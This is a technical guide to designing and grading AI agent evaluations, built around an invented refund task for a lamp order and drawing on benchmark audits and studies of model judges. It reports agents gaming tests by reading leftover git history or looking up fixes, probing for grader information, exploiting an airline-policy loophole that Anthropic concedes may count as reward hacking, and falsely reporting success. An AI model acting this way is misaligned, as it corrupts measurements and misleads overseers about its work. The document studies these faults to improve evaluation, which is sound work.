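1. *The rule doesn't say what counts as success.* Two support workers read a transcript in which the agent offered a replacement lamp, and only one of them passes it. The author has the customer ask for a refund and changes the rule to "the database shows a refund on the customer's order".
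2. *The agent can't get the information it needs.* The author tries to write a reference solution and gets stuck at once, because `find_order` needs an order number or an email address with a zip code, and the scripted customer has neither. The author puts order number 5120 in the request and gives the customer the correct zip code, 97205.
3. *The rule accepts the wrong amount.* The lamps cost $30 each, and a run that refunds $60 passes. The customer now writes that the other lamp is fine, and the rule requires exactly one refund, of $30. The author also adds a requirement that the reply mention a wait of five working days for the money.
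4. *The rule contains a hidden requirement.* Every run now fails. The author knows about the five days from working at the shop, but neither the policy text nor any tool result mentions them. The author removes the requirement.
5. *The rule lets a forbidden shortcut through.* In one passing run, the agent never asked for the zip code. The rule now requires the correct zip code before the refund.
6. *The task expires.* The order has a fixed delivery date, so a month later the 30-day limit has passed and the agent rightly refuses. The author sets the test system's clock to 12 days after delivery.

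The final version of the invented task looks like this:

- Request: "One of the two lamps in order 5120 arrived broken. The other one is fine. Please refund the broken one."
- Starting state: order 5120 contains two lamps at $30 each, delivered 12 days before the date on the test clock, with zip code 97205 and no refund.
- Scripted customer: gives 97205 when asked for the zip code, and otherwise repeats the request.
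- Rule for success: the database contains exactly one new refund, for $30 on order 5120, and the customer gave the correct zip code before the agent issued it.
- Reference solution (one of several ways to pass): look up order 5120, read the policy on damaged goods, ask for the zip code, refund $30 and tell the customer.

These defects were found by trying to do the task by hand, asking a second person for a verdict, or looking at what passed and what failed. Most would have been hard to see by rereading the draft. The revisions also made the customer clearer than real customers often are. Testing how the agent handles an unclear customer takes separate tasks in which it should ask a question.

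### Cases where the agent should not act

If every task in the suite ends with a refund, an agent that refunds everyone gets a perfect score. Worse, the team will push the agent in that direction, because each change that makes it more likely to give refunds looks like an improvement.

When Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude chatbot, it included both questions that need a search and questions that don't. A model that searched for almost everything would have scored well on a suite made up only of the first kind. The model should search when asked about the weather, for example, but answer "who founded Apple?" from what it already knows. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to the instructions and the tests, because correcting for too many searches tended to produce too few, and vice versa.

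The invented lamp task has natural counterparts in which the agent should refuse. The lamps might have arrived 40 days ago, the customer might give the wrong zip code, or the order might already have a refund for the broken lamp. The most useful counterparts change only one fact, so that the agent can't pass by reacting to the general look of the request.

Tasks in which the agent should refuse a request, such as a refund after the 30-day limit, are easy to grade badly. The correct final state is a database with no new refund, but an agent that crashes immediately also leaves the database in that state. *τ-bench*, for example, at one time counted empty responses as successful. The rule for grading a refusal should therefore also require an action from the agent, such as telling the customer that the 30-day limit has passed. Running the whole suite with a dummy agent that does nothing is a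 quick check, since it should fail every task.

### When the test is at fault

A low score can come from a flawed test as well as a bad agent. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce results from scientific papers using the papers' code and data, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% within days, with no change to the model. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) reports the score after each change to the evaluation.

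| Setup | Score of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Original harness and grading | 42% |
| Claude Code as the harness | 78% |
| Claude Code, with eight tasks regraded and one removed | 95% |

Some of the grading had been too strict. The maintainers had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a range calculated from those runs. When all three runs gave the same number, an answer could fail because of a tiny rounding difference. Anthropic mentions a grader that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. Some task descriptions had more than one valid reading, but the grader accepted only one. The task the maintainers removed was impossible because it needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked.

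These repairs account for 17 of the 53 points, and the change of harness accounts for the other 36. The maintainers don't know why changing the harness helped so much. The original harness wasn't worse for every model, since the older Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points higher with it than with Claude Code. The maintainers suggest that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that the detailed instructions in the old harness held back a more capable model.

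The grading faults had gone unnoticed because weak agents seldom got far enough to trigger them. When the benchmark was new, the best score was about 20%. Opus 4.5 often solved a task by a correct method that the task's writers hadn't expected, and the automatic grader marked it wrong. A team that moves to a stronger model should therefore recheck its old tasks, especially the last few that still fail.

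A test can favour an agent that disobeys its instructions. According to Anthropic, several METR tasks told agents to reach a stated score but passed them only if they exceeded it. Claude models that stopped at the stated score failed, while models that ignored it and kept going did better. When METR (2026) revised its suite of 170 tasks, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40 more, generally because the description was confusing, the task was easy to game or the scoring contained errors.

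Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench*, in which Cuadron and colleagues had reported errors in 2025, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. To see how much these errors mattered, Rabanser and colleagues also compared results on all 50 tasks with those on the 26 sound ones. All the models were clearly more accurate on the sound tasks, though part of that gain could come from the faulty tasks also being harder. The models' confidence ratings also matched their results better. A wrong answer key makes an agent look overconfident when it solves a task and is sure of its answer. Consistency between runs didn't reliably improve.

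Faults on this scale are common even in benchmarks that many companies rely on. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 tasks in one revision. One task had asked for a database query in PostgreSQL while its tests expected Spark SQL, a different dialect. After the repairs, the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code rose by 12.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and five software engineers then reviewed each flagged task. They judged 249 broken, while a parallel review by AI agents, supervised by a researcher, found 200. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, which it had made only months earlier.

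Some of those tasks were broken in the agents' favour, because their tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the share that the AI reviewers found. Leading models had already reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, so if 30% of it is broken, they must have passed some of the broken tasks. Errors that raise the score are easy to miss, because a team usually starts looking for faults when a score is disappointing. If the team rereads only the failures, its corrections can only raise the score, so it should reread some of the passes too.

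A success rate of 0% over many runs is the clearest warning that a task may be broken. Anthropic writes that when a leading model fails a task 100 times out of 100, the task is most often broken, and the team should check the description and the graders before blaming the agent. An OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified partly supports this. Engineers examined 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The other 40% or so may simply have been hard for o3. The rule is safer for short, routine jobs than for tasks designed to defeat the best models. If the agent failed the invented lamp task in all of 30 runs, the author should first put the reference solution through the graders. If it fails, the task or the grader is wrong. Even if it passes, the agent may have failed because of a requirement it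 couldn't have known about or a misleading tool description.

Repairing a task makes its old scores hard to compare with new ones. Under Terminal-Bench's current policy, maintainers rerun a task if they change anything the agent encounters, such as the instructions, tools, data or computing resources. If they change only the grader, they regrade the saved results. If they correct only the documentation, they keep the old scores.

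### A clean starting state

Leftovers from earlier runs can distort a score in either direction, so the team has to reset the environment before each run. If one run of the invented lamp task ends with a correct refund and nobody restores the database, the agent in the next run may see that the order already has a $30 refund, tell the customer and stop. A grader that looks only for one $30 refund would pass this run, although the agent paid nothing. A careless agent that didn't notice the first refund would pay again and fail.

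Files left over from earlier runs can also contain the answer. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history, the saved record of changes to a project's code, which still held work from previous runs. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, found a similar problem on SWE-Bench Pro, where the fix may be in the project's history or on the internet. In 63% of the successful runs of Claude Opus 4.8, the agent had looked up the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Some of that drop might have occurred because the agent could no longer use the internet for legitimate purposes, such as reading documentation.

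Agents have sometimes searched for information about how they are scored, so the success rule, the reference solution and old transcripts should be out of their reach. Terminal-Bench does this by running the grader in a separate container, a sealed-off environment with its own files, which receives only the agent's finished work. The maintainers keep that work so they can regrade it when they correct a grader.

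Runs that share equipment can fail for the same reason. If ten runs fail because their shared disk is full, the team learns very little about the agent. Any calculation that treats these as ten independent failures will understate the uncertainty in the results.

### Computing resources

The memory, processor time and time limit given to agents that write and run programs affect their scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment that began when the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the computing system, mostly unrelated to the model's ability.

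Each Terminal-Bench task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system had guaranteed each container that amount but killed the container as soon as it went over. The leaderboard's system allowed brief peaks. To measure the difference, Anthropic ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same model, harness and tasks.

| Limit on resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limit |
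|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | Within the range of chance |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising the limit to as much as three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes. The success rate barely changed, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4. Fewer crashes can't explain all of that gain, even if every run that avoided a crash had succeeded. The agent was also solving tasks with methods that a tighter limit rules out.

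In one task, for example, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, which works if memory is plentiful. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and need far less memory, so the limit affects which model looks better.

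The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran each of 227 problems ten times, and increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of computing resources and a higher ceiling, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain. It advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below three points until benchmark publishers document and match these settings. Terminal-Bench has since adopted the method, and also gives every task an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely reach.

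A refund agent uses little memory, so its team can worry less about this setting, but timeouts still matter. Anthropic has noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly at busy hours, though it hasn't measured the effect. If the shop tests its old agent on a quiet Sunday and the new one on Monday morning, a few extra timeouts could make the new one look worse. Alternating runs of the two versions over the same hours would test both under similar conditions.

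## Checking the result and the tool calls with code

Once a task has a clear rule for success, a program can often apply it. Anthropic recommends using code wherever possible because coded checks are fast, cheap and repeatable, and a developer can see exactly why one failed. But a coded check accepts only the variations its author allowed for, and it can't judge qualities such as tact, which need a person or a model judge.

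### What code can check

The most useful thing to check is the outcome. WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, checks the site's records to confirm that an order exists, since a confirmation page doesn't prove it. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, inspects files, settings and databases after the run.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of checking the final state. A program can compare the whole database with the expected one, or it can run *assertions*, small functions that each test one fact, such as whether the customer's phone has service. Comparing the whole database also catches unwanted changes elsewhere, but it fails a run that made a harmless extra change. Assertions allow such changes but miss any damage they don't test for. The telecom tasks use only assertions, which the benchmark's software validates by confirming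 that they hold once every step of the reference solution is complete, and not before.

*Unit tests* work well for evaluating coding agents. They are short programs that run a piece of code and compare its result with the correct one. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent's fix must make the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before.

When the agent has to give an answer, a program can require an exact match or allow a tolerance:

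`|answer − expected| ≤ tolerance`

A tolerance makes sense for a measurement, but a $30 refund should be exactly $30. Free text is harder to search because a search for "30" in the refund agent's reply also matches "within 30 days", while a search for "$30" misses "30 dollars". The reply can matter as much as the records. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a run of a *τ²-bench* airline or retail task passes only if the database is right and the agent has told the customer all the essential information.

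Code can also check the transcript. It can require certain tool calls, forbid others and limit the parameters a call may use. Anthropic's sample refund test, for example, caps the refund amount at $100. Code can also count turns, tokens and seconds. The sample test fails a run that takes more than ten turns, but only records the tokens and the time.

### A full check for one refund

In the invented lamp task, a customer who bought two $30 lamps in order 5120 wants a refund for the broken one. The Python program below is a complete check. `before` and `after` are copies of the shop's database, and `calls` lists the tool calls with their results. `diff` and `added` stand for small helper functions.

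```python
def passes(before, after, calls):
    # End state: exactly one change in the whole database
    changes = diff(before, after, ignore=["reference", "time"])
    right_state = changes == [added("refunds", order=5120, amount=30)]

    # Route: zip code before any refund, right order, no more than $30
    zip_given = False
    for call in calls:
        if call.tool == "send_message" and "97205" in call.result:
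            zip_given = True
        if call.tool == "issue_refund":
            if not zip_given or call.order != 5120 or call.amount > 30:
                return False
    return right_state
```

The first part requires exactly one difference between the two copies, a new $30 refund on order 5120. It ignores the refund's reference number and time, which differ in every run. The second part fails the run if the agent called `issue_refund` for the wrong order, for too much money, or before the customer had given the correct zip code.

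The limit on the amount is needed because the database would show a completed $60 refund but not a rejected one. Suppose the agent tried to refund $60, the payment system rejected it, and the agent then refunded the correct amount, $30. The database would look perfect even though the agent had tried to pay out double.

Here are four invented runs of the task.

- *Timeout and retry.* The agent looks up the order, reads the policy and gets the zip code. The first call to `issue_refund` times out without paying, so the agent calls it again and succeeds.
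- *Late zip code.* The agent looks up the order, reads the policy and refunds $30. Only then does it ask for the zip code, which turns out to be correct.
- *Promise only.* The agent looks up the order, reads the policy, gets the zip code and writes "I'll refund $30 for the broken lamp now." No tool call comes with this text, so the loop ends.
- *Repeated lookups.* The agent looks up the same order eight times, then does everything correctly.

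| | Timeout and retry | Late zip code | Promise only | Repeated lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database only | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| All four tools used, in any order | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Exactly the four expected calls, in order | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Full check | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Number of tool calls | 5 | 4 | 3 | 11 |

The fixed sequence fails all four runs, including the two in which the agent served the customer properly. A list of required tools is too lenient and passes the run in which the agent paid before checking who was asking.

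A limit of ten tool calls would have failed the run with repeated lookups. The customer got the right refund and probably noticed at most a delay, so the shop would do better to record the number of calls and investigate if the average rises. A hard limit makes more sense for questions to the customer, who has to answer every one.

### Grading the outcome or the route

Anthropic prefers to grade what the agent produced rather than how it got there. But an agent can reach a correct end state by breaking the rules. These "corrupt successes" seem to be common. Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each airline and retail task in *τ-bench*. A model judge then checked for broken rules, false statements, claims of actions never taken, and neglected requests or questions. Between 27% and 78% of the successes had at least one of these faults, depending on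 the model and the type of task. Counting only successes without these faults lowered Mistral's success rate on the retail tasks from 68% to 16% and Kimi's from 61% to 27%, which reversed their ranking.

The researchers read all 131 flagged airline runs and agreed with the judge in about 94% of them, so few were false alarms. But their count gives a misquoted policy the same weight as an unauthorised refund, so it doesn't measure the rate of dangerous behaviour. They also found runs that passed by luck. Occasionally, the simulated customer approved an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could carry it out.

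Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) found an even higher figure in *Willful Disobedience*. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions, then checks transcripts against those rules. Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score on *τ²-bench*, 48 broke at least one rule.

Many of these violations were trivial. The most common was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which AgentPex recorded 449 times in 140 runs. In one airline run, the agent cancelled the two bookings the customer wanted cancelled, but lost points for remarking that her itinerary now made more sense. It also lost points for not looking up the bookings again afterwards, which was a step in a plan that a language model had written for the task. A second lookup is sensible if cancellations can fail silently, but scoring an agent against a predicted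 plan has most of the same problems as scoring it against a fixed sequence.

Adding up violations can also hide the serious ones. o4-mini scored 81 out of 100 for following the required workflow, compared with 59 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it was the only one of the three models tested that skipped a required identity check, which it did seven times. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers separate instructions an agent must obey from advice.

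So a workable rule is to check the end state in every task and to require particular steps only where order or permission matters. A step belongs in the check if the shop would object to a run that skipped it but still left the database correct. The zip code step meets this test, but reading the policy doesn't, because the shop would hardly object to an agent that applied the policy correctly without rereading it.

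Most such constraints will concern calls that change something. *SABER* (2025) analysed runs of three models on *τ-bench* and found that each additional deviation in state-changing calls cut the odds of success by 55% to 92% on airline tasks and by 87% to 96% on retail tasks. Deviations in lookups did not predict failure. This is partly due to the scoring, since *τ-bench* judges success largely by the state of the database, which a lookup can't change. The check should still forbid lookups the agent has no permission to make, such as opening another customer's order, even though they leave no trace in the final state.

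### The airline loophole

This rule doesn't settle what to do when an agent obeys every written rule but produces a result that the task's author wanted to prevent. Claude Opus 4.5 did this when it found a loophole in *τ²-bench*. In some of the airline tasks, a customer with a basic economy ticket asks to change flights. The airline's policy forbids changes to such tickets, and the test counts a refusal as the correct response.

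Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, a report published with the model's release, describes two ways the model found around the policy. In one, it cancelled the reservation and booked a new one for the desired dates, reasoning that this wasn't a change. In the other, it used a clause that lets all passengers, including those in basic economy, change cabin. It upgraded the customer to a cabin where the policy allows flight changes, and then changed the flight.

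Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the upgrade a legitimate solution. The policy allowed each step, and the customer would pay the extra fare. On this view, the test's author overlooked a valid answer. The original *τ-bench* even includes an example in which the agent refuses to change a basic economy flight and proposes cancelling and rebooking instead.

The airline could reply that the restriction helps make the ticket cheap, and that it becomes worthless if the agent shows every customer how to avoid it. Anthropic concedes in the system card that the upgrade led to an outcome the policy was meant to prevent, and in the announcement that similar behaviour elsewhere could count as *reward hacking*, which means gaming a rule or objective in an unintended way. Anthropic also has an interest in presenting its model's failures as successes.

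When Anthropic reworded the policy to explicitly rule out any path to a changed flight, the model stopped using the loopholes. This suggests that the original policy was incomplete and didn't clearly call for the refusal that the test required. Failing the agent for using a loophole would be fair under the new wording, but under the old wording the check should probably accept either a refusal or the upgrade.

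The choice affects comparisons between models. Anthropic corrected the airline tasks, fixing the loopholes and several other errors. On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the older Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. On the corrected ones, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%. The published scores don't show how much of the difference came from the loopholes. Sierra has since added several of Anthropic's fixes to the benchmark.

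The invented shop would have the same problem if it refused refunds after 30 days but allowed exchanges at any time. An agent could exchange a 40-day-old lamp and then refund the replacement. If the shop wants to stop this, it should forbid it in the policy before any check fails an agent for it.

### Agents that wrongly report success

Checking the end state also protects the team from an agent's inaccurate account of its own work. *Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such accounts are. Its agents operated a desktop computer, either by clicking and typing in response to screenshots or by calling tools through MCP. The study compared two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters. The "Thinking" version writes out its reasoning before each action, and the "Instruct" version doesn't. Both attempted each of 309 tasks five times, with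 the same harness and tools and up to 50 steps per attempt.

| | Thinking | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 34.5% | 19.5% |
| Tasks on which the agent wrongly declared success | 21.7% | 33.0% |

These rates are shares of all tasks, but a user who sees only the agent's final report would want to know what share of its success reports are false. If the agents declared success on every task they solved, that share is 39% for the Thinking version (21.7 out of 56.2) and 63% for the Instruct version (33.0 out of 52.5). If they solved some tasks without declaring success, the shares are higher.

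Some tools also contributed to the failures by reporting success when they had changed nothing, such as a find-and-replace tool that found no matching text. In a related experiment, nearly all tool calls ran without an error message, but none of the 23 find-and-replace calls or 16 file conversions had the intended effect. A check that only required a successful `find_and_replace` call would have passed all 23.

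Rates from such small models don't apply to leading ones, but larger models make similar mistakes. In the airline runs that Cao and colleagues read, GPT-5 repeatedly promised to take an action the customer had confirmed, then never made the tool call, much as in the invented promise-only run.

### Partial credit and subgoals

A pass-or-fail check scores the promise-only run zero, the same as a run that crashed at the start. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components, because an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is closer to working than one that fails immediately.

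Simple addition can mislead, however. Suppose the lamp task gives one point each for finding the order, reading the policy, getting the zip code and refunding the right amount. The promise-only run gets three points out of four. So does a run that refunds $30 without ever asking for the zip code, which is a security problem. Sharma and colleagues avoid this by marking some scores as critical and using them as a ceiling:

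`score = min(lowest critical score, weighted average of all scores)`

If the zip code is critical, the run that skipped it gets 0 and the promise-only run keeps its 0.75. But the customer in the promise-only run still hasn't received any money, so the team should report partial credit alongside the pass rate.

Partial credit is more informative in long tasks. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, each of which depends on earlier ones. An agent that fails at the first subgoal and one that fails at the ninth both leave the final document unfinished, so checking only that document would give both zero. With partial credit, two models that complete nearly the same share of tasks differ considerably.

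| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with every feasible subgoal completed | 74.8% | 75.7% |
| Feasible subgoals completed | 93.1% | 85.6% |
| Average steps per completed subgoal | 4.9 | 7.2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol missed 6.9% of the subgoals, all of them in the 25.2% of tasks it didn't complete. If those tasks were of average length, it missed roughly a quarter of their subgoals (6.9/25.2), or two or three out of nine. The same calculation for Opus 5 gives about 59%, or five or six out of nine. Sol therefore tended to fail late in the task and Opus 5 early, so a developer would look for different faults in each.

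A final score also doesn't show wasted effort. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its goal. Models also differ in how soon they give up on impossible subgoals, such as those that need a menu option that doesn't exist. Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on these, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8.

Writing code to check 2,814 subgoals in 31 applications would take a great deal of work, so *OSWorld-Pro* uses GPT-5.6 Sol as a model judge, which reads the whole run with its screenshots. To test the judge, 25 annotators and reviewers spent more than 5,000 hours labelling runs step by step. The judge's verdicts on whether the agent had completed a subgoal matched the human labels in 94.1% of cases, close to the 95.6% agreement between two people. The judge was much worse at deciding whether a single step had made progress, scoring 74.7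 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure where people scored 94.1. Its completion rates are therefore more trustworthy than its assessments of which steps helped.

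## Using a language model as the judge

People can judge qualities that code can't, such as whether the agent explained a refund clearly, but they are slow and expensive. Many teams therefore use a *model judge*, a language model that grades a run, usually against written criteria called a *rubric*. In Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent, the rubric requires the agent to show empathy for a frustrated customer, explain the resolution clearly and base its answer on the policy it looked up.

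A model judge can be wrong, and it can give different verdicts on the same transcript, so the team has to test the judge much as it tests the agent.

### Writing a criterion and checking it

In an invented first draft, the refund team gives its judge this line:

> The agent communicated well and gave the customer accurate information.

Suppose that in one invented run of the lamp task, the agent correctly refunds $30 and then writes, "I've refunded $30 to your card, and we'll send you a new lamp free of charge." The shop has no such offer. One reader might pass the run because the message is friendly and the refund is real, while another might fail it because of the lamp. Anthropic warns that vague rubrics lead to inconsistent judgements. The team moves the part about tone to a separate criterion and rewrites the rest:

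- Criterion: every fact the agent states and every promise it makes has support in a tool result or the policy text.
- Pass: all of them have support. Example: "I've refunded $30 to your card", after `issue_refund` returned "refund created".
- Fail: at least one has no support, or a tool result contradicts it. Example: "The money will arrive by Friday", when neither the policy nor any tool result gives a date.
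- Unknown: a tool result that the judge needs is missing or cut off.
- Evidence: the whole conversation, every tool result in full, and the policy text.

The run with the free lamp now clearly fails. The rubric omits the refund amount and the zip code because code already checks them.

If the judge gives a separate verdict for each criterion, the team can see what went wrong and measure how often the judge is right about each one. However, splitting up the grading can make the judge less accurate. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* compared five grading methods on four expert-graded benchmarks with five language models. The simplest method, a single rubric, reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points and beat more complex methods, including one that broke the grading into separate criteria. The experiment measured how close the judge's scores were to the experts' scores,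 so it doesn't show whether the judge could identify the rule an agent had broken.

A reasonable compromise is to have the judge read each transcript once and return several verdicts. The judge in *MM-ToolSandBox* does this for five criteria: whether the agent completed the task, followed the details of the instructions, used its tools validly, avoided side effects and gave accurate information. A run passes only if it meets all five.

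An "unknown" option lets the judge avoid guessing when it lacks the evidence to grade a run. A person can then review the runs marked "unknown". If there are many, the judge's input is probably missing evidence.

A judge can be confident in a wrong verdict when it lacks evidence. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) describes a model that checked an agent's actions before they took effect. To save space, the software gave it only the first 800 characters of each message. In one run, the status of a customer's order began at character 950 of a tool result, so the checking model never saw it and rejected a legitimate change to the order five times, mostly on the grounds that nothing in the conversation confirmed the status.

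The judge also needs rules for what counts as evidence. *MM-ToolSandBox* lets it count tool results and the database as evidence but not the agent's own claims, so an agent can't pass just by reporting success.

The last step is to compare the judge's verdicts with those of experts. For example, two support workers might label 200 runs of the refund agent without seeing the judge's verdicts. The team would use 80 of the runs to choose examples and adjust the rubric's wording, and keep the other 120 for the test. Testing the judge on those 80 runs would overstate how often it agrees with the experts, because the team would have changed the wording until the judge got those runs right.

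The experts may disagree with each other, which limits what a comparison can show. In Im's study, two people read the same airline and retail policies and agreed in only 65% of 120 runs on whether the agent had complied. After a meeting to settle the criteria, they agreed in 74%.

The labelled runs should also cover the languages that customers use. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) damaged good answers and asked a small model to choose between each original and its damaged version. The model chose the original 82% of the time in English and 66% in Swahili. These figures are rough, because the test used only ten source answers per language and no agent transcripts, but they are a reason to check each language separately.

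### Why agreement can mislead

Reporting the comparison as the share of runs on which the judge and the experts agree can make a useless judge look good. If 90 of 100 runs are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time and catches no failures.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

`kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)`

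Chance agreement is how often the judge and the experts would agree if each kept the same pass rate but assigned passes and fails independently of the other. Here the experts pass 90% of runs and the judge passes 100%, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 90%. Kappa is (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0, on a scale where perfect agreement is 1.

Two other figures are easier to act on. *Recall on bad runs* is the share of bad runs that the judge flags (marks as failed). The *false-alarm rate* is the share of good runs that it flags. Some studies report *specificity* instead, which is 1 minus the false-alarm rate.

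Here are two invented judges on the same 100 runs, of which 10 are bad.

| | Passes everything | Flags 17 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs flagged | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Good runs flagged | 0 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
| Agreement with experts | 90% | 89% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.53 |
| Recall on bad runs | 0% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 10% |

The judge that catches eight of the ten failures has the lower agreement. It also creates extra work for anyone who reviews its 17 flags, because nine are false alarms, and none of the percentages directly measures that work.

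*MM-ToolSandBox* had a similar result with its second judge, which checks whether the simulated user behaved plausibly. A human annotator labeled the user's behavior plausible in 90 of 100 transcripts. The judge agreed with 77 of the annotator's labels, while passing every transcript would have matched 90, and its kappa was 0.14. It caught four of the ten implausible simulations and wrongly flagged 17 of the 90 plausible ones.

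Kappa doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes. The same researchers tested four models as judges of the agent's work. Three experts labelled 100 transcripts and, by majority vote, rated 56 of the runs bad.

| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | Bad runs flagged | Good runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 0.74 | 82% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 0.71 | 96% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 0.68 | 84% | 16% |
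| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 0.58 | 96% | 41% |

Qwen and Sonnet have almost equal results in the first two columns, but Qwen passed ten of the 56 bad runs and Sonnet passed only two. The researchers chose Sonnet because they would rather have scores that were too low than too high. A shop deciding whether to let an agent handle money might well make the same choice, if it has people to review the false alarms.

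The choice of judge also affects the published scores. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 48.8% of the tasks according to the Sonnet judge, 53.5% according to Gemini and 58.5% according to Qwen. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, so a team can compare two versions of an agent with an imperfect judge as long as it uses the same judge for both. Even then, a judge may be biased towards agents from its own model family. The Qwen judge scored Qwen agents 6.8 points higher than the Gemini judge did, but other agents only 1.3 points higher.

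### A check that caught none of 23 defects

The lowest recall was for an automatic quality check on a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied the check on simulated conversations for a coffee brand in Singapore, each with five to nine customer messages. Human reviewers read the conversations and tool calls to find what the check had missed. The check had caught two of nine recurring problems in one batch and none of 23 defects in another, which had 100 conversations.

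The zero arose partly because the program that decided whether a conversation had failed didn't use the scores from the system's model judge. The judge scored each conversation for how well the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's tone of voice and personalised its service. The program recorded a failure only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

In a set of 220 conversations, the judge itself wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of them. Of these notes, 114 described faults in confirming the order or keeping track of the cart, and the judge scored 113 of those under "brand voice" because the rubric had no better category. Half of the 30 recurring problems that the reviewers found across all batches belonged to categories missing from the rubric, such as safety and keeping track of the order.

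In one scenario, the customer asks what is in the cart, then writes, "actually I just realised I'm allergic to dairy — go ahead and confirm anyway." A safe agent would check the cart for dairy before placing the order. The judge also put this problem under "brand voice".

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the defects and that the rubric and the software then lost them. That fits the data, but nobody checked how many of the 125 notes were correct. The judge reported a suspected bug in 57% of conversations, so many of its reports may be false alarms. The conversations all came from one agent and included an unusually large share of difficult cases, so "one in five" isn't a general estimate of what model judges catch.

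The refund team can easily test its own system for the wiring fault by feeding in a transcript with a known serious failure and checking whether the release stops.

### Consistent verdicts that missed forbidden actions

Much of the fault in the ordering agent's case lay outside the model. Im tested the judge's verdicts on 2,160 runs of the airline and retail tasks in *τ²-bench*. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read each transcript twice, without access to the company's policy or the correct final state of the database.

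The judge's two verdicts on a transcript matched 98.2% of the time, but they agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of runs. Nearly all the disagreements were runs that the benchmark failed and the judge passed. There were 929 of these, out of 1,007 runs the benchmark failed.

The benchmark's scoring can also be wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled whether the agent had handled the task correctly in a sample of 120 runs. When the sample was weighted to represent all 2,160 runs, their labels agreed with the benchmark 82% of the time and with the judge 58% of the time. The judge wrongly passed about 40% of all runs and wrongly failed about 2%.

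In 11 of the labelled runs, the agent made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that the customer had no right to cancel. The conversations could still be polite and end smoothly. The judge passed all 11. Im then tried stronger models, giving them complete transcripts, with or without the policy. In the table, a fully correct run is one that the people found correct in every respect.

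| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule in code | 0 | 2 |
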